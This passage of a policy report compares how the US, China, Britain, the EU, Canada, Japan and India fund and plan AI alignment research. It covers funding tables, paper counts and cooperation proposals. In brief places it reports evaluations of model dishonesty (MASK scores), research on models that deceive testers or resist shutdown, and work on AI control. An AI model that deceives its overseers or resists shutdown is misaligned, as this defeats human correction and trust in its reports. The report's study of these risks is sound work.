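Supporters of cooperation argue that an AI accident in one country can hurt everyone. The *Consensus* compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. It relies partly on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), in which Ben Bucknall of Oxford and colleagues found verification mechanisms and shared protocols to be promising areas for cooperation. Verification would let a company or state prove that it is keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. For instance, a chip might record how much computing power a training run used, so that inspectors would not need to see the model.

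The case against sharing is that safety and capability are hard to separate. Training models to follow instructions began partly as alignment research, and it turned unpredictable text generators into products people would pay for. Making an agent more reliable also makes it more useful to a military. Tests can be sensitive too, because a detailed test for help with biological weapons shows which steps are difficult. Bessent told CNBC that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and anyone who shares that view will not want to help China catch up.

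How strong these objections are depends on what is being shared.

| What to share | What a rival could gain | Is sharing wise? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and risk thresholds | Very little | Yes |
| Incident reports | Knowledge of a company's weaknesses | Yes, if they leave out details that would help an attacker |
| Methods for detecting hidden abilities | Better tests, but also a way to train models to pass them | Share the method and keep the test questions secret |
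| Verification tools | A way to check the other side's promises | Yes, though both sides must be able to inspect the tools |
| Basic alignment research | More dependable models | Usually, since most of it is published anyway |
| Companies' training methods | A better product | Rarely |
| Detailed weapons tests | Help for attackers | No |

AI Forge intends to release its results under an open licence, and Chinese universities publish their work on oversight and deception, so an official ban on cooperation would do little to keep this research from a rival. It would, however, stop the two sides from checking each other's results. Decisions about sharing unpublished information, such as how a model behaved in pre-release tests, are harder.

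Chinese experts also set conditions. Cai supports exchanges on model evaluation, attack testing and incident reports, but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and proposes narrower projects, including technical exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises. She warns that one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack. This risk is a good reason for governments to have a channel for communicating about incidents, even if they share nothing else.

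The Chinese experts' proposals, the *Consensus* and Bessent's plans for the dialogue all cover test methods and incident reports. In a small first joint project, both sides could run the same test for hidden abilities on a model that anyone can download, then compare the results. Neither would have to reveal a commercial secret, and both would learn whether their testers can reproduce each other's findings.

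## How the national approaches compare

Britain and Canada provide most of the traceable public money for alignment research, although neither country's national AI strategy describes this research in detail. The United States has the most precise wording, but DARPA had listed no AI Forge awards by late October 2026. China's newest five-year plan mentions interpretable algorithms, but the country's grant agencies have spent little on using them for safety.

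| | What the text names | Force | Who carries it out | Money | Delivered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | "Interpretable" algorithms and *anquan* technology | Plan approved by the legislature, with no target for this research | Grant agencies, universities and state laboratories, none with lead responsibility | No set sum; 22–30 million yuan for one grant round on interpretable AI | More papers, three editions of a voluntary safety framework, state tests of models |
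| United States | Interpretability, control and robustness | White House recommendation | DARPA, with NSF and CAISI | Up to $1.5 million per first-round project | 15 research challenges, more than 40 CAISI evaluations |
| United Kingdom | "Foundational" safety research; the institute's own agenda names alignment and control | Ministerial decisions, no law | AI Security Institute and ARIA | £27 million (partly private) and £59 million | 60 alignment grants, tests of more than 30 models |
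| European Union | Assessment of systemic risks, including loss of control | Law that binds companies | Companies, supervised by the AI Office | €9 million tender, €15 million research call | Code of Practice, first requests for information |
| Canada | Technical safety research and models with safety "at their core" | Government strategy, no law | Safety institute, CIFAR and LawZero | C$27 million for CIFAR, up to C$150 million for LawZero | 12 safety grants in 2025, four alignment grants |
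| Japan | "Trustworthy AI" and a stronger safety institute | Cabinet decision under a law without fines | Safety institute | No separate sum for safety research | Testing guides |
| India | Tools against bias, deepfakes and privacy leaks | Spending programme approved by the cabinet | Universities and other partners | ₹20.46 crore | 13 projects, none on alignment |

### Research named in a plan or implied by a law

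The American plan names the research topics and the agency that should lead the work, so anyone can check whether it happens. Britain's national documents are much vaguer, and its detailed agenda came from scientists at the institute. The EU's AI Act doesn't require alignment research, but companies will struggle to meet their duties under the Act without such research.

How much research the Act leads to depends partly on the companies it regulates. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. They don't have to disclose that these are choices. One company might stop looking for deception after 1,000 clean tests and another after 100,000, and both could report that they found none. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal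 these choices without dictating them. It would also show researchers where companies rely on judgment because no good method exists.

Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable powers. In October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements" but would contribute to best practice that might later inform formal standards. Its advice could still gain some legal weight through the EU, because the EU's Code of Practice measures companies against the forefront of research.

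### An institute, a defence agency or a network

Britain opened its alignment fund in July 2025, the month the White House published the Action Plan, and the British institute announced its grants less than seven months later. DARPA took about ten months to publish its research challenges and thirteen to close the first round of applications. This comparison somewhat overstates Britain's speed, because the institute already had technical staff and a research agenda when it opened the fund, while DARPA first had to agree with companies and defence agencies on which problems to research.

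One clear advantage of the slower route is that DARPA's partners are likely to use the results. It also receives much of the American money. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023) puts the Defense Department's share of federal AI spending in 2022 at about 85%.

China and India rely on networks of existing bodies, none of which is individually responsible for making sure alignment research gets done. Canada began in a similar way, with a small office that left most research to others, but has since promised most of its money to one organisation. The British model is the quickest of the three to set up, though it may also be the easiest to shut down.

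### How the stated reason shapes the research

Governments that justify safety research by national security tend to fund systems that keep following their operator's orders under attack, as the United States does through DARPA. Britain's institute also describes its work in terms of security, but it is mainly concerned with human control and puts more effort into studying models that deceive their testers. Canada and Japan want people to trust AI enough to use it, a goal that testing and reliable products serve more directly than basic alignment research does. India's projects mostly respond to harms its citizens already face.

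China is the hardest case to classify because its stated reasons don't match its binding rules. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority in its own right. Regulators remain focused on information security and political content, so the Asia Society expects proposals for cooperation on loss of control to make little progress. It sees better prospects for cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI.

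That assessment may be slightly too pessimistic. It followed the Shanghai conference in July, and in September TC260's voluntary framework gave much more space to models that resist shutdown. Several people the Asia Society spoke to also blamed American chip restrictions for leaving Chinese developers with too little computing power for testing. This is plausible, though a company with scarce computing power still chooses how to divide it between testing and building the next model.

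### What the money comes to

Comparing the programmes requires one currency and one period. The table below uses round exchange rates of $1.33 to the pound, $1.15 to the euro, 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, 14 cents to the yuan and 83 rupees to the dollar. The yearly sum is

$$\text{yearly sum} = \frac{\text{programme total} \times \text{exchange rate}}{\text{years}}$$

For Britain's Alignment Project, this is £27 million × 1.33 ÷ 2, or about $18 million a year. The two-year period is an assumption, and the table marks the other assumptions.

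| Programme | Total | Years | Yearly sum | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Alignment Project | $36 million | 2 (assumed) | $18 million | $600,000 |
| UK: Safeguarded AI | $78 million | 4 (assumed) | $20 million | Not known |
| US: AI Forge, assuming five projects a year at the maximum | $7.5 million | 1 | $7.5 million | Up to $1.5 million |
| China: the two NSFC projects with some bearing on safety | $0.8–1.4 million | 3 | $0.3–0.5 million | $420,000–700,000 |
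| EU: AI Office tender and "Explainable and Robust AI" call | $28 million | 3 (assumed) | $9 million | Not known |
| Canada: CIFAR's safety programme | $19 million | 5 | $4 million | $144,000 (2025) |
| Canada: LawZero | $108 million | 5 (assumed) | $22 million | One recipient |
| India: Safe and Trusted AI | $2.5 million | 5 | $0.5 million | $190,000 |

Together these come to about $81 million a year, or a fifth of Fox's upper limit for the world's yearly alignment spending. Britain and Canada account for nearly four-fifths of this total, though the exact share depends heavily on the assumptions. If LawZero spends its money over ten years and DARPA makes ten awards a year, the two countries' share falls to about two-thirds. If a stricter count leaves out CIFAR's programme, the EU money and India's projects, which mostly go to other subjects, their share rises to almost nine-tenths.

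Individual grants differ less than the totals do. A Chinese team on one of the two relevant projects would get about as much as the average British team, and the money would probably buy more in China. Britain's total is larger because it funded 60 teams.

Safety funding can be compared with a wider AI budget in only three of the seven jurisdictions. India set aside 0.2% of its AI mission for safety. The EU money is about 0.5% of Horizon Europe's annual AI spending. This estimate assumes that the programme now spends about €1.5 billion a year on AI, since the Commission plans to double that spending to more than €3 billion. Canada's promised funding for LawZero equals 6.5% of the C$2.3 billion national strategy, but may not be part of it. The other four countries spread public AI spending over so many agencies that any percentage would be guesswork.

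The total also omits ordinary research grants and the salaries of institute staff. It excludes Germany's share of the LawZero money, up to another C$150 million, because the table covers EU programmes and not those of member states. However, it includes some private money in the British fund, and it may count Canada's C$1 million contribution to that fund twice, once in the British total and once in CIFAR's.

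### Safety papers by country

Counting papers provides a check on budget comparisons, since researchers can publish on safety without a dedicated programme. *AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, gives figures for 2019 to 2024. It counts a paper for every country where an author works. The last column shows how many papers are among the most cited tenth worldwide.

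| Country | Safety papers | Growth over the period | Highly cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 209 |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | Fewer than 100 |

Chinese safety papers do about as well as American ones by this measure, with roughly 14% of each country's papers in the top tenth. India's figure is 4%, so its very fast growth has not yet brought comparable influence.

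The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that safety made up about 2% of all AI research. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to find safety papers in a large collection of research with English titles and abstracts. They describe their definition of safety as very broad and warn of false positives. The American share was higher, at 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

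A rough figure for China takes one more step. China produced 0.57 times as many safety papers as the United States. Poleg, in *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, found that Chinese institutions appeared on about twice as many AI papers in 2025. Safety's share of Chinese AI research, compared with its share of American research, is therefore about

$$\frac{\text{China's share}}{\text{US share}} \approx \frac{6{,}772 / 11{,}829}{2} \approx 0.29$$

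If the American share is 5%, China's would be about 1.4%. The true figure is probably higher, because the calculation applies China's 2025 lead in AI papers to earlier years, when the lead was presumably smaller. The safety count also misses papers published only in Chinese. The estimate is more reliable in showing that China's share is lower than in showing by how much. The Observatory's researchers also found that Chinese authors were less common in safety research than in AI research overall.

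Two further checks suggest treating all these counts with care. In the Observatory's earlier update, American authors accounted for 30% of about 45,000 safety papers from 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500. The newer figure is lower even though it covers a later period in a growing field, so the data or the method must have changed. The definition of safety research affects the counts even more. The Observatory's total for China averages 94 papers a month, while *The State of AI Safety in China* found fewer than 15 a month on frontier safety around the start of 2024. Most of what the Observatory counts as safety research is therefore probably not about keeping advanced systems under control.

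### What studies of national strategies measure

Studies that compare national strategies have an even bigger problem with categories. Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 strategies with labels such as "Ensure Safety and Security", "Safe and Responsible AI" and "Mentions Explainability of AI". None of these separates technical safety research from a general promise that AI will be safe. A plan for safe self-driving buses and a plan to study deception in frontier models could receive the same label. Their research category has sub-labels for laboratories, skilled workers and collaboration, but none for research topics. They suggest adding AI safety frameworks in future work, which would help if the new labels distinguished research from regulation.

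Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, scored 56 strategies on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They found that the familiar division into American, European and Chinese models doesn't fit the texts. Their analysis groups China with India and Japan, and Canada with France and Germany. This is useful for understanding economic priorities, but none of the eight scales measures funding for alignment research.

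Antoine and Chalmers also point out that the result depends on which document they choose. The United States would appear elsewhere on their map if they used its legislative recommendations of March 2026 instead of the Action Plan. Comparisons of safety research have the same problem. The British fund came from an institute's own decisions, so it would not appear in a study of the 2021 strategy.

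A 2023 study by Denford and colleagues can be used to check how well such scores predict spending, though it wasn't designed for that. It rated 34 strategies on six attributes, including a governance category that covered security and risks. The United States scored high on all six and Canada low on all six. Yet three years later, Canada has promised far more money for alignment research than AI Forge is likely to spend in its first year. The researchers had warned that a complete strategy doesn't guarantee good execution.

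### Safety results for the models themselves

Plans, grants and papers matter only if they eventually make AI systems safer. Concordia AI tracks whether frontier models are becoming safer through a platform that tests them independently. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control was stagnating. In August, it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The rise may partly reflect more capable models, so it doesn't necessarily mean that developers have become more careless.

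The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 leading developers worldwide. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that only four models scored above 80 on MASK, a test of whether models are honest, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

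The split between misuse and loss of control fits companies' incentives, since misuse brings bad publicity sooner than poor oversight does. Researchers also have fewer proven remedies for loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry, with no company scoring above C-. Both organisations exist to reduce AI risks and may grade strictly, but that would not explain why one area scored lower than the others.

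Companies sell the same models in many countries, so these results can't show which national plan works best. They do indicate where public research would be most useful, but India's projects, China's compulsory tests and the American cyber assessments mostly concern other problems.

### Does naming the research in a plan change anything?

The United States provides the longest test because its 2016 research plan explicitly called for value alignment research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026.

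| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 999 | 8.3% |

Three years after the American plan, these conferences had accepted almost no safety papers, and six years after it, safety papers were still only 1% of the total. Conference figures leave out the many safety papers that appear only as preprints or blog posts, so the early figures understate how much safety research was being done. But if the plan had changed what American universities worked on, the effect would probably have been clearer in these figures. The most likely reason it wasn't is that the plan had no budget.

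The recent plans also cannot be the main cause of the later growth, because the share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, before the Action Plan, Britain's alignment fund or China's 15th Five-Year Plan existed. The arrival of ChatGPT and its rivals is a better explanation, though the NSF programme and the British institute, which both began in 2023, may also have contributed.

China's monthly number of frontier safety papers almost quadrupled between early 2024 and April 2026. Conference papers on safety from all countries rose from 370 in 2024 to 999 in 2026, and the 2026 count does not yet include the third conference. The two counts use different definitions, but Chinese output seems to have grown at roughly the same pace as the whole field. It would probably have risen a great deal even if China's plans had not mentioned safety.

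Grants are stronger evidence than trends because each one ties a specific team to a specific task. By this test, Britain's fund clearly had some effect. The UK government reported awards to 60 projects in eight countries, and many other scientists wrote proposals on a subject that may have been new to them. But a list of grants doesn't show whether the teams would have done the work anyway.

The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and turned down 41, so it could find out by checking in two years what the unsuccessful teams went on to do. If most of them found other money and carried on, the fund made less difference than it seems, but if they returned to their old subjects, it made a lot. The successful proposals were presumably better on average, so the fairest comparison would be between teams just above and just below the cut-off. DARPA could do the same with its applicants if it keeps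 the scores.

Relabelling is harder to detect. A researcher who has worked on robustness for ten years can add "AI safety" to the first line of a proposal and change nothing else. Of the nine conference papers on safety in 2019, five had links to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. Most of the growth therefore came from people outside the established safety groups, who may be newcomers or may have relabelled their existing work. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts will often fail to distinguish the two.

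The mix of subjects suggests that at least part of the growth comes from relabelling existing work as safety research. The conferences accepted 657 papers on interpretability and 298 on adversarial robustness, both of which were academic subjects before the current interest in safety. They accepted only 34 on scheming and deception and nine on control, where there was much less older work to relabel. Funders could test for relabelling by checking whether a team's experiments changed after a grant, or only the introductions to its papers.

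Companies and charities would also have done much of this research without a government plan. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the conference papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Open Philanthropy is credited in 120, far more than any other charity. But companies can scale back their voluntary efforts. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, in some cases by making the promise depend on what competitors do.

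A law could prevent that kind of retreat, and the AI Office will soon have evidence on whether it does. Companies must describe their test methods in their reports, so the office can see which companies adopt better methods as enforcement begins and which only document what they were already doing. If the office published a summary every year, outsiders could judge too.
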